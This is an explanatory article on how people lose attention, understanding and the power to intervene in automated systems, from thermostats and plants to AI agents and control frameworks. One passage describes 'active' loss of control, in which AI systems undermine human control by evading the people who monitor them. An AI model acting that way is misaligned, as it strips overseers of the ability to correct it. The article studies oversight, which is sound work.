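# Human Oversight of Complex Systems That People Started but No Longer Meaningfully Guide

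## Oversight of automated processes: the basic ideas

Human oversight means that people monitor an automated process and can question, correct or stop it. The subject developed around aircraft and industrial plants, where machines took over work that people had done by hand and those people became supervisors. It now also covers trading programs, benefits systems and artificial intelligence. In all these settings, a supervisor can formally remain in charge while gradually losing track of what the process does.

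*Making Sustainability Sustainable* (Yang, Newman and Forlizzi, 2014) gives a small example. In 2012 a software developer in Arizona installed a Nest, a thermostat that builds a heating and cooling schedule from its owner's adjustments. Thirteen months later, researchers asked him to look at the device's operating record, which showed that the air conditioning had been cooling his house at weekends while he was away. His "away" setting was 80°F (27°C), although on ordinary days he let the empty house warm up to 85°F (29°C). Asked why the setting was lower, he answered, "Oh, I have no idea." He thought it had been like that since he installed the thermostat, and he had not looked.

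The thermostat still worked. Its owner had bought it, he paid the electricity bill, and he could have changed the setting from his phone at any time in those thirteen months. His lapse wasted some power, and many lapses like it do even less harm. The same drift is more serious when the process decides who receives a benefit or which scan a doctor looks at. A person still guides a process meaningfully if they can notice what it does, understand it well enough to judge it, and redirect it in time. Of these three abilities, the thermostat's owner had kept only the ability to redirect it.

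### Overseers and loops

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines professional oversight as an activity that an organisation assigns to particular people, who monitor a system's operation and output and intervene when the law, an agreed criterion or their professional judgement calls for it. One of its examples is a hospital program that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head. A radiologist who reads a scan with the program's help is doing the task, while a senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses and a safety officer who monitors the program's behaviour for drift are providing oversight. The European Union's AI Act legally requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems.

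Engineers and lawyers describe an overseer's position relative to a control loop, the repeated cycle of sensing a state, deciding what to do and acting. If a program that pays suppliers' invoices waits for a clerk to approve each payment, the clerk is in the loop. If each payment goes out after ten minutes unless the clerk cancels it, the clerk is on the loop, watching and able to step in. A clerk who reads a list of the week's payments on Friday, after the money has gone, is out of the loop.

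*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a person in the loop from a person on the loop by what happens when that person does nothing. In the loop, no decision comes out, because every decision must pass through the person, who acts as a "gate". On the loop, the process continues, and the person is a "switch" who can divert it. A clerk who must approve decisions is therefore in the loop and one who can only cancel them is on it, even if their screens look almost identical. One person can hold different positions towards different parts of the same machine. The paper describes a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, chooses a route by itself unless the driver overrules it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for any driver to correct. The driver can at most influence the emergency braking in advance, by adjusting its sensitivity.

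The term for the clerk who reads the list on Friday is less settled. Baum and Laux would place that clerk on the loop, at a delay, because the review can change how the program handles later invoices. But the review changes nothing about payments already made, and for those "out of the loop" is the plainer description. Slowness alone does not put a person out of the loop. The test, as Baum and Laux put it, is whether the person can act before the output takes effect. If the program holds the week's payments until the clerk has read the list, the clerk can stop any of them, however long the reading takes.

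A person's position in the loop is also a poor guide to their state of mind. Under Baum and Laux's definition, a mandatory signature is still a gate when signing has become routine, even if the signer is not prepared to refuse or would not know when to. Psychologists therefore also use "out of the loop" to describe a mental condition. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, use it for operators who have gone from doing a job to watching it and have lost track of what is going on. These operators may still be at the console with full authority to intervene.

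### Not checking, and following wrong advice

Automation complacency occurs when people check an automated system less, usually after it has worked well for some time. For example, a night-shift engineer who used to walk round the pumps every hour may now go only twice a night because the control system has never missed a fault.

The word "complacency" sounds like a reproach, and its technical definitions do carry one. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper that develops a scale for measuring the tendency, finds that most definitions share three elements: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than some norm requires, and performs badly as a result. The norm is awkward because someone has to decide how often an engineer should check the system, and hourly checks may be a waste of time if it fails once in ten years. Requiring a bad result is also awkward, because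 two engineers with the same habits could then differ only in their luck, and nobody could identify the complacent one until something failed. It is clearer to define complacency as reduced checking and to ask separately whether the reduction did any harm.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's advice, or to rely on the absence of a warning, despite contrary evidence. A pharmacist makes an error of commission by dispensing the standard dose that software recommends when the patient's open chart records failing kidneys. The pharmacist makes an error of omission by assuming a drug is safe because the software raised no alert, when the chart records an allergy to it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, adopts a definition by Mosier and colleagues that covers both errors, under which people use the machine's cues as a "heuristic replacement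 for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning a rule of thumb used instead of checking for themselves.

Complacency is a failure to look, while bias concerns how much weight a person gives the machine's output when other evidence is available. The engineer who skips a round never sees the leaking seal, whereas the pharmacist has the chart but trusts the software over it. Errors of omission can be harder to classify, since a person who misses a fault that set off no alarm may have failed to look, or may have looked and taken the lack of an alarm to mean that nothing was wrong. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) treats the two as overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. A stricter timetable of rounds would help the engineer but not a pharmacist who has already opened the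 chart.

### Situation awareness and skill

Situation awareness is a person's current understanding of what a system is doing, what that means and what it will do next. An anaesthetist has situation awareness if they see the pressure reading on a ventilator climb, take this as a sign that the patient's airway is narrowing, and expect an alarm within a minute. This understanding goes out of date quickly. After a ten-minute break, the anaesthetist may not know how the patient is doing, even though their medical knowledge hasn't changed.

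Deskilling, which is slower, is the loss of a skill because a machine now does the work that maintained it. For example, a ship's officer who has navigated by satellite for fifteen years can no longer fix a position with a sextant. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation can take practice away from the people who must step in when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues add that people who start their working lives with AI tools may never acquire the skill at all. An organisation that relies on them as backup has the same problem, even though they have not lost a skill.

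### AI agents

Much of this vocabulary comes from cockpits and control rooms, and researchers now apply it to AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out many steps towards a goal without instruction at each step. For example, an agent asked to find out why a shop's refunds go out late might search the order database, read the code of the refund program, change a line, run the tests and write a report. Developers make this possible by connecting an AI model to tools. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists memory, a computer interface and web browsers among these tools. The definition of an agent in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also specifies that it works "with little to no human oversight".

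Many agents ask the user for permission before certain actions. The shopkeeper who wants the refunds fixed is then also the overseer who must judge whether a change to the code is safe. Mitchell and colleagues describe how users in this double role stop paying close attention to what they approve after many routine requests, an effect called approval fatigue. Few of these users have been trained as overseers, and *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) predicts that overseeing agents on less critical tasks will become common among a wider range of people.

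### What makes a system complex

The economist Herbert Simon, in his 1962 essay *The Architecture of Complexity*, described a complex system roughly as one with "a large number of parts that interact in a nonsimple way". His point was that someone may know every part, and every law by which the parts interact, and still find it hard in practice to work out how the whole will behave. A benefits system might have separate rules for income, housing and disability, each clear to the official who wrote it. A change in how the income rule counts sick pay could then move a family across a threshold in the housing rule and cut a payment that nobody meant to cut.

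This kind of complexity grows when many people change the system. Storey (2026), a professor of computer science, draws on Peter Naur's older idea that a program consists of both its code and a theory in its developers' minds of what the program does, how it carries out their intentions and how they could change it. In a large project, each person holds only part of that theory. Storey recalls a team of students who built a product quickly and by the seventh or eighth week could not make a simple change without breaking something else. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey talked with them, nobody on the team could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

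For the purposes of oversight, a system is complex if it has many interacting parts, many people have changed it, and no single person can predict its behaviour from the parts. A thermostat hardly qualifies, although even its schedule can differ from what its owner intends. *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (Yang and Newman, 2013) describes another Nest owner, who turned the temperature down for a visiting daughter who was pregnant and disliked the heat. The device added the change to its schedule as if it were a habit. But a puzzled owner can read the schedule in a minute. The students had nothing similar to read, and finding out why a payment stopped in a benefits system with thirty years of amendments may take weeks.

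### Attention, understanding and the power to intervene

A person can lose touch with a process in three ways. They can lose attention, so they no longer notice what the process is doing. They can lose understanding, so that even if they notice what it is doing, they cannot explain its behaviour, judge whether it is right or foresee what a correction would do. They can lose the power to intervene, so no action available to them would change the outcome in time.

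The division has a basis in the philosophy of oversight. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that overseers are effective only if they have sufficient causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions. Causal power is the power to intervene, and knowledge corresponds broadly to understanding. Attention falls under self-control, which includes the ability to stay focused on the task. The condition on intentions concerns overseers who could prevent harm but do not want to, which is a different problem from drift.

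People can keep one of these abilities and lose another. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone who supervises a fleet of self-driving vehicles on shifts so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. That supervisor may understand the vehicles and have a working stop button, but still fail to press it in time. Storey's students worked on their program for weeks and could edit any line of it, but they no longer understood it. Someone whose stop button is disconnected may watch closely and understand what is going wrong, but be unable to do anything about it. Sterz and colleagues call such buttons "pseudo-options". The thermostat's owner had a working control but had lost both attention and understanding, though he could have regained them in one evening.

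The losses reinforce one another. Someone who stops watching a changing system will eventually understand only how it used to work. Losing understanding also makes the power to intervene much less useful, because a person who cannot predict what the stop button will do has good reason not to press it. Gaube and colleagues accordingly argue that the capacity to intervene depends on both the understanding to recognise when action is needed and the control to carry it out.

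Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, knowledge and self-control together are also enough to make a person morally responsible. It may be unfair to blame an overseer who lacks one of them, even if that person still has the title and the liability. Gaube and colleagues warn against arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. Blame may still seem fair when someone could easily have kept these abilities but let them lapse, as with the thermostat. It seems much less fair for an employee whose managers set a pace at which nobody could read what they were approving.

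### What different kinds of evidence can show

How often each loss happens and how much it matters are empirical questions, and very different kinds of evidence bear on them. Theory can show that something must fail under stated conditions. For example, nobody can veto an action that is over before they could have read about it. But theory cannot show how common those conditions are. Laboratory experiments are the best way to isolate causes, because the researchers decide who watches a reliable machine and who watches an unreliable one. However, experiments are artificial, because participants know they are being tested and experimenters usually have to plant faults far more often than they would occur in a real plant to have enough to count.

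Measurements and fieldwork in hospitals and software teams capture real work and its consequences, sometimes over many months. Comparisons are less clear in these settings, because a ward that adopts a new tool may already have differed from the ward next door. Official investigations of failures can reconstruct who knew what, and when, in more detail than any experiment can. However, because they start from failures, they leave out systems that no one understood but that ran for years without trouble, so accident reports cannot show how often lost understanding leads to harm.

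Companies' own disclosures are often the only evidence of how AI is used inside the companies that build it, and each company chooses what to count and what to publish. Laws are evidence of what legislators expect from an overseer, such as the ability to interpret a system's output or to stop the system. Only the other kinds of evidence can show whether an overseer with two hundred cases in the queue can actually do these things.

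## What it takes to guide a process after starting it

Engineers, philosophers and political theorists have all tried to state in general terms what people need to keep guiding a process they have started, and the failures they describe are often ordinary.

### Control that comes too late

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued that making a machine does not guarantee that people can always interfere with it, contrary to a belief he had met among the public. Wiener was a founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. He conceded that people may eventually be able to understand any machine. But a fast machine can finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so, and by then criticism is too late to prevent anything. He compared the people in charge to a driver whose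 car hits a wall before they can react and brake.

The argument depends on feedback as well as speed, because the power to stop a machine is useless to someone who does not know that it needs stopping. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which patients may have sound muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand up because they get no information about their body's position. Similarly, the owner of a bottle factory that runs for maximum output might go bankrupt, with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles, before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The factory does not run too fast for a person to follow, and someone could have counted the bottles in an afternoon, but the information reached the owner too late.

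Wiener had one piece of direct evidence. Programs that learned checkers from the record of their past games could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. This shows that a maker may be unable to foresee what a machine will do. Wiener also concluded that the programs had escaped their makers' fully effective control, which is a generous reading because a programmer who loses at checkers can still turn the machine off.

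### Drift that nobody decided on

In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner described changes that, unlike Wiener's bottle factory, have no owner and no switch. People adopt many technologies, each for a narrow purpose, and the technologies then interact in ways that no person or institution anticipated, even though everyone still controls their own device. Winner called the result technological drift.

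One of his examples comes from Pertti Pelto's study of the Skolt Lapps (now usually called Skolt Sámi), reindeer herders in northern Finland who took up snowmobiles in the 1960s. The machines let them round up the reindeer in a single operation, so they gave up the winter herding that had kept people and animals in close contact. The tame reindeer went wild. Fewer calves were born, possibly because the mechanised roundups strained pregnant females, and the herds shrank. Many families could not afford to buy and run the machines, sold their animals and left herding altogether. A highly egalitarian society very quickly became unequal. The herders knew why they wanted snowmobiles, but none of them had chosen these effects. A family could stop using its snowmobile and go back to dogsleds, but it could hardly have brought back the tame herd on its own.

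Winner thought some of these effects could be foreseen. Cities could have anticipated rising noise and limited it before it harmed anyone's health, but the original plans seldom included measures to prevent side effects. Winner chose his cases to illustrate drift, so they don't show how common it is. Pelto himself stressed how differently individual herders adapted.

### Four requirements, and a program that buys flour

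*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it will happen anyway, and a lottery winner did not control the draw. The paper lists four requirements for control: the ability to set and reset goals, a working control loop, requisite variety (enough different responses to handle the situations that arise), and subgoals that serve the main goal.

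An invented example shows how each can fail. A chain of twelve bakeries installs a program that buys its ingredients. The program places 240 orders in an eight-hour day, one every two minutes, and each order becomes binding after 30 minutes. One buyer oversees the program and can cancel any order before it becomes binding.

In March the chain closes three bakeries. Each used 100 kg of flour a day, so the program should now buy 900 kg, but nobody changes its target and it keeps buying 1,200. The buyer checks orders against that target and finds nothing wrong. After thirty days the warehouse holds 9,000 kg of surplus flour. The control loop is meeting its target, but the target is outdated. Chin and colleagues compare this kind of failure to a tourist who refuses to leave a blocked road to the airport, misses the flight and loses the whole holiday, when a small change of plan would have saved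 it. Goal-setting can also fail completely, as when a deadlocked parliament cannot pass any bill. Or people may change their goals for the worse, like researchers who set out to do good research and end up wanting a long list of publications.

The control loop can break at sensing, deciding or acting. A bus company that plans its routes from its phone app's data will overlook many elderly passengers. A lorry driver may see ice but not slow down, and a surgeon may perform the right operation too late. *Autonomous Technology* describes a much larger sensing failure. In 1966 American analysts were good at counting the bridges, roads and railway tracks that bombing had destroyed in North Vietnam. Those counts did not directly show whether the bombing was achieving its purpose, which was to reduce Hanoi's ability to support the war in the South. An evaluation in the Pentagon Papers found that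 the bombing had had no measurable direct effect on that ability. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists another possible failure, in which the process receives the right command but does not respond as expected. In the bakery example, a supplier might receive a cancellation and deliver anyway.

Even an intact loop can be too slow. The buyer can stop a bad order only if

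time to notice + time to judge + time to act < time until the order binds.

Suppose the buyer gets a report every hour, needs 15 minutes to work out whether an odd order is a mistake, and needs another 5 to cancel it. The buyer won't see an order placed just after a report for 60 minutes, so cancelling it takes 80 minutes in all, and the limit is 30. The buyer can stop only mistakes made in the last 10 minutes before a report, or one-sixth of them if they are spread evenly over the hour. A better cancel button would barely help, because most of the delay comes before the buyer sees the order. An instant alert would cut the total to 20 minutes if the buyer read it, but experiments on complacency give reason to doubt that the buyer would.

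Requisite variety, an idea from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, is in its simplest form a counting argument. Suppose a controller faces *d* disturbances and has *r* responses, and any one response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance. At least one response must then serve *d*/*r* or more of the disturbances, so there will be at least *d*/*r* different outcomes. With twelve disturbances and three responses, there will be at least four outcomes. If only one outcome is acceptable, the controller needs twelve responses. In practice, one response often works for many disturbances, as an umbrella does for many kinds of rain, so only disturbances that call for different responses count.

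Chin and colleagues extend the idea to time and quantity. A thermostat that measures the temperature once a year lacks variety however powerful the heater is, and an office that can answer one information request may be unable to answer a thousand. At 15 minutes each, the bakery's buyer can properly check 32 of the day's 240 orders. If a fault in the price data produces ten bad orders at once, the buyer cancels the first after 20 minutes and could not cancel the second until 40, by which time the other nine are binding. A button that pauses all buying would stop all ten, but it would also stop the order of flour for tomorrow's bread. Chin and colleagues call what a system can do its intrinsic variety and what it will actually do its effective variety. Only effective variety counts towards control, so the button does not add to the buyer's control if the managers have forbidden its use to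 protect the flour supply.

Subgoals go wrong when part of a system succeeds at something that harms the whole. The bakery's program looks for the lowest price per kilogram. Butter costs €6 a kilogram, or €5 if the chain orders 2,000 kg, but the chain can use only 1,000 kg before it spoils. The program buys 2,000 kg for €10,000 when 1,000 kg would have cost €6,000, so each kilogram used costs €10. People do the same when a measure stands in for a goal. Chin and colleagues imagine a delivery driver who earns a bonus for scanning each parcel at the right address, and who keeps the parcels after scanning them. Stricter rules can align subgoals with the overall goal, but they also limit how the system can respond. A ban on buying more than 1,000 kg of anything would have prevented the butter mistake, but it would also prevent the chain from stocking up before a lorry strike.

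Chin and colleagues acknowledge that the four requirements overlap. One can blame the loss of the space shuttle Challenger on a rubber seal that could not withstand cold, which is a lack of variety, or on a launch schedule that conflicted with safety, which is a misaligned goal. One could likewise blame the surplus flour on a failure to reset a goal or on a subgoal that no longer served the business. The list is therefore more useful as a set of questions to ask about a system than as a way to predict which systems will fail.

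### Is anyone in control at night?

The framework leaves open which people must be able to do all this, and when. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, give a permissive answer, developed mainly for weapons that select their own targets. Under their "tracking" condition, the system must be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under their "tracing" condition, every outcome must be traceable to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. They do not think human presence is enough, because someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light goes on is in the loop but controls very little. The idea remains contested, and Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, note that it still has no universally accepted definition.

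According to Sterz and colleagues, an individual overseer must have causal power, knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. The overseer's knowledge can be imperfect, but it must be enough to recognise the danger and know which available action would avert it. Because Sterz and colleagues tie effective oversight to moral responsibility, it matters whether an overseer has a real choice. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash than overseers with such a choice. This finding is about how people see their own part in an accident and does not show that a choice would have helped them prevent it.

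*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes between control and oversight, which most writers on the subject conflate. It defines control as operational, happening before or during a system's operation, and oversight as happening afterwards or at the level of policy and governance. Oversight can detect a fault, but preventing harm always takes some form of control, though no person need be involved at the time. For example, fuel injection in an engine runs too fast for anyone to supervise, so engineers control it by setting its limits in advance.

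These accounts differ on what happens when the bakery's program keeps buying after the buyer goes home. Suppose the purchasing manager has approved a rule barring the program from buying eggs from any supplier under a food-safety warning. At 2 a.m., the authorities issue a warning about the usual supplier. The program orders from another supplier, the order becomes binding at 2:30, and the buyer reads about it at 8.

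This purchase was plausibly under meaningful human control as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define it, because it responded to the manager's reason for the rule and to the new fact, and anyone can trace it to the manager. The buyer was not an effective overseer of the order under the conditions Sterz and colleagues set, because the buyer was asleep until it was too late to change it. Manheim and Homewood would class the manager's rule as control and the buyer's morning review as oversight. The review could correct a mistake afterwards but could not have prevented one.

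They are partly answering different questions, one about a whole system and the other about a particular person. Manheim and Homewood show how much the answer depends on where one draws the system's boundary. If a worker inspects the products of an automated line, managers can describe the worker as overseeing the line or as part of a larger system that controls its own output. But the disagreement has practical consequences as soon as something happens that the manager did not foresee. If news of a lorry strike arrives at 2 a.m. and no rule covers strikes, the program no longer responds to the manager's reasons and nobody is awake to step in. Manheim and Homewood argue that limits set in advance are enough only where designers can specify the relevant systems and situations. In cases that people did not foresee, somebody has to be present with enough time to act.

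### Loss of control, active and passive

The *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control much more strictly. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the 2025 edition's definition, in which general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition, as quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". The newer wording plainly covers cases in which people know how to regain control but doing so would be extremely costly.

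The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguishes active from passive loss of control. In the active kind, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, for example by evading the people who monitor them. In the passive kind, people hand important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast to "allow for or incentivise meaningful oversight". The word "incentivise" extends this to people who could check the system but have no good reason to spend the time. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) names competitive pressure and strong trust in the systems' decisions as causes. According to the 2025 report, researchers have paid more attention to the active kind.

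Passive loss of control fits awkwardly with the definitions. The bakery chain's staff may no longer understand the purchasing program, but they can still switch it off and telephone the mill. By the reports' standard they have not lost control, although on Chin and colleagues' account, where control comes in degrees, they have lost some. The case does fit the definitions if the chain dismisses its buyer, forgets which suppliers are reliable and signs contracts that only the program can manage, because switching the program off might then close the shops for weeks. On this reading, passive loss of control begins with an arrangement that people can easily reverse and becomes serious as reversing it gets harder.

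### Whole institutions

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to entire societies, and call the result gradual disempowerment. Chin and colleagues summarise the argument as saying that incremental changes brought by AI could leave humans "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", without any sudden takeover. The economy, culture and the state could each stop serving human preferences because their incentives change. For example, a government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its citizens educated and employed. If most of its revenue came from automated companies, it would have less reason to do so, even if every official meant well. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people have lost, limiting AI's influence and strengthening that of humans.

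The argument is a forecast, and critics can question both its values and its mechanism. Before the argument appeared, the philosopher Sven Nyholm (2022) disputed the general assumption that control is good and losing it is bad, because controlling others can be a great wrong. His objection has less force here, because the influence people would lose in this scenario is mostly over their own lives.

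The political scientist Charles Lindblom, whose work Winner discusses at length, offers a stronger challenge to the mechanism. Lindblom held that societies are too complex for anyone to grasp as a whole and that nobody needs to. Officials make small changes to address the problems in front of them, and almost every important interest has some agency or group as its "watchdog". If one body neglects a value, another will defend it. On this view, the small steps of gradual disempowerment are a reason for hope, because people would notice each one and push back.

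Winner replied that nothing guarantees such a good result, since small, sensible improvements had also produced the modern city, with its congestion and social ills. Lindblom's scheme depends on slow change, as he recognised, and on watchdogs powerful enough to be heard. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario casts doubt on the watchdogs too, because a press, a court or a trade union could come under the same changed incentives as the institutions it watches. Whether that would happen is an empirical question that neither side has settled. The disagreement suggests checking whether the groups that object to a change can still get it reversed.

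### If nobody was ever in control

Some writers reject the idea that people lose control of such processes, because they think people never had it. Chin and colleagues attribute this view to Lee (2021) and discuss a more elaborate version by Watson and Brezovec (2025), who hold that outsiders can disturb a social system but never command it. Winner traces the idea from the Athenian statesman Solon, who warned that nobody can tell how an action will end once it has begun, to Hannah Arendt, who observed that every action sets off endless chains of further actions. If this view is right, the Skolt herders never controlled their future, so they could not have lost that control to the snowmobile.

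The best reply is to concede that absolute control is impossible but maintain that people can have more or less control. Chin and colleagues agree that nobody can be certain of achieving a goal or have a response to every disturbance. But some people can steer a process fairly reliably towards what they want while others cannot, and those who can may lose that ability. Watson and Brezovec themselves recommend observing how a system works and shaping its conditions, which Chin and colleagues consider very close to what they mean by control. The herders never controlled the weather or the price of meat, but they once had tame reindeer and later did not. The objection does show that anyone who claims people have lost control of a process should be able to name something those people could once do and no longer can. This is easy when the claim is about a buyer who used to be able to explain every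 order, and much harder when it is about "society" losing control of "technology".

### When delegation is control

The other objection is that handing over the details is how people control anything large. A shepherd with a dog moves the flock without directing each sheep. Chin and colleagues' delivery company gets its parcels delivered without deciding how its drivers take a corner. Holding on to details can even reduce control. Chin and colleagues cite the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's "control paradox", in which an institution has to give up some control at a lower level to reach its larger aims. They suggest, for example, that managers who restrict skilled employees too tightly may get worse solutions from them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that delegating to a machine doesn't automatically end human responsibility either, since people can answer for the result without a special,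 exclusively human power over every decision.

All of this applies to delegation that works. The shepherd can see where the flock is and can call back the dog. The delivery company keeps control only while it can check that parcels arrive without relying on the driver's own scans, and can change the driver's instructions or replace the driver. Delegation without these abilities is closer to abandonment, even if the paperwork looks the same. The bakery's owner can therefore know nothing about any single egg order and still be in control, as long as someone counts the stock, someone notices when the shops' needs change, and the chain could still buy its flour without the program. It is harder to say how far such checks on results can replace an understanding of how the program works.

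## Why people's understanding falls behind a system as it grows

People usually understand a system best while they are building it or still running it by hand. Later they get less practice, the system gains new parts, and the people who knew it best move to other jobs.

### What automation leaves to the operator

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains how automating a plant can make its operators' work harder. A designer who considers operators unreliable tries to remove them by automating every task that can be automated. The operators keep the remaining tasks, which may be an arbitrary collection. They mostly watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

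Taking over manual control requires physical skill. When experienced operators move a process to a new level, they make few adjustments and the output changes smoothly. Beginners overshoot and then overcorrect, so the process swings around its target. The skill of judging how much to adjust and when fades without practice, so a former expert who has spent years watching may handle the controls like a beginner. That operator also cannot easily tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction.

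Taking over also requires knowledge of the process. People build this knowledge by acting on the process and seeing what happens, and they recall it more easily the more often they use it. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Manual operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An emergency allows no time for that. Something has usually gone wrong when an operator has to take over, so the operator also needs more skill than normal.

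More reliable automation makes the problem worse because operators take over less often. Suppose a plant with five crews needs a manual takeover once every two years, so each crew handles one about every ten years. If engineers make the automatic system ten times as reliable, each crew will handle one about every hundred years. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. Simulators can provide some of the missing practice, but not for faults that nobody has thought of.

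Monitoring an automated plant is also difficult. The plant uses a computer because the computer makes certain decisions better than people do, yet the operator must judge whether those decisions are acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault becomes too large to correct.

The paper is five pages of reasoning, supported by other people's studies and a few anecdotes. At one automated plant, managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. The argument matters least where a plant can safely stop, which an aircraft in flight cannot do. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap.

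### Accidents that nobody could foresee

Bainbridge's operators could have understood their plant with enough practice. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will surprise even people who know them well. His theory of "normal accidents" classifies systems by interactive complexity and how tightly their parts are coupled.

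*When Accidents Are Normal* quotes Perrow as saying that parts of an interactively complex system can affect each other "outside the normal production sequence". *Normal Accidents*, an encyclopedia entry on his theory, gives the example of Lake Peigneur in Louisiana, where the people running an oil rig on the lake and a salt mine beneath it did not understand how their operations were connected. In 1980 the rig drilled into the mine. The lake drained within seven hours, and a canal that normally carried water towards the Gulf of Mexico flowed backwards and formed a 150-foot waterfall.

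Tight coupling means there is no slack between parts, so a change in one directly affects the next. An electricity grid is tightly coupled because generation has to match demand from moment to moment. A disturbance in Atlanta could show up in frequency measurements in Albany, New York (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2018).

People can usually manage a system that has only one of these properties. A university is complex, but a mistake in one department may take weeks to affect another, which leaves time to correct it. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so engineers can prepare for most of the ways it might fail. In a system with both properties, small faults can combine in ways that nobody expected and spread before anyone works out what is happening. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the structure of the system, even if they are rare.

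The obvious remedies have drawbacks. Perrow argued that backup equipment adds parts and therefore more ways for parts to interact. He also thought no organisation could fully meet the needs of a system that is both tightly coupled and complex. Tight coupling requires central authority and strict procedures because there is no time to debate, while complexity requires people on the spot who are free to respond to what they see.

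Other researchers replied by studying aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and nuclear plants that seemed to have the dangerous properties but rarely had serious accidents. They called these high-reliability organisations. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists their practices, including constant vigilance and training, learning from near misses, and simulating failures. Carrier crews handled the conflict over authority by keeping a chain of command that was normally strict but letting a junior sailor who saw danger on the flight deck halt operations.

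The dispute is hard to settle with accident records, because an organisation without accidents may be skilled or lucky. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the safety history of American nuclear weapons and found enough close calls to side largely with Perrow. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* argues that Perrow recognised real difficulties but was too pessimistic about dealing with them.

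The high-reliability cases suggest that people can keep up with a dangerous system if their organisation pays for constant practice. But a carrier crew can repeat much the same drill for years, while the software in an automated benefits system rarely stays the same for long. Few offices that run such a system pay for anywhere near as much practice.

### Programs that outlive their makers' understanding

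The computer scientist Meir Lehman began by studying the growth of an IBM operating system, and from 1974 onwards he proposed a set of "laws" of software evolution. A program in real use must keep changing to stay useful, because the world around it changes. As it changes, it becomes more complex unless someone does extra work to simplify it. Lehman also held that developers and users need time to absorb each release, so they can't stay familiar with a program that grows too fast.

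Complexity can grow faster than size because each new part of a system might affect every existing part. A program with 10 parts has 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs of parts that might affect each other. With 80 parts it has 80 × 79 / 2 = 3,160 pairs, so eight times as many parts produce about seventy times as many possible interactions. Good designers prevent most of these interactions by keeping parts separate. That may help explain why the Linux kernel was an exception to Lehman's claim that familiarity limits growth. In 2000 Michael Godfrey and Qiang Tu found that the kernel had grown at an accelerating rate. Much of the growth was in device drivers, which programmers can write without knowing most of the rest of the kernel.

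Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main product of programming is the theory of the code in the programmers' minds, rather than the code itself. Storey later took up this idea. Someone who has the theory can say which real-world activity each part of the code serves and justify why it is the way it is. Naur held that documents cannot fully convey this knowledge because it depends on recognising similarities between situations. People can do this without being able to state a rule, much as they recognise faces.

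His main example is a compiler, a program that translates programming languages into computer instructions. Group A had written one that worked very well, and group B set out to extend it. Group B had the complete program text, full documentation and access to group A for advice. But in several major cases it proposed patches that would have destroyed the compiler's simplicity, even though the compiler already had suitable features, which the documentation discussed at length. Group A spotted the problems at once and suggested simple solutions. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without group A's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

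Naur said a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. The program may keep running and producing useful results, and people notice its death only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. He thought it "strictly impossible" to recover the theory from documents alone, and advised having a new team solve the original problem from scratch.

"Strictly impossible" is too strong for the evidence, which is two cases that Naur had seen or heard about. Newcomers can learn a good deal about an old program by reading it, running it and breaking it. But the compiler case shows that capable, motivated people can have every document and still miss the point of a design, and that they gain a lot from being able to ask the people who made it.

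### Debt in AI-written code

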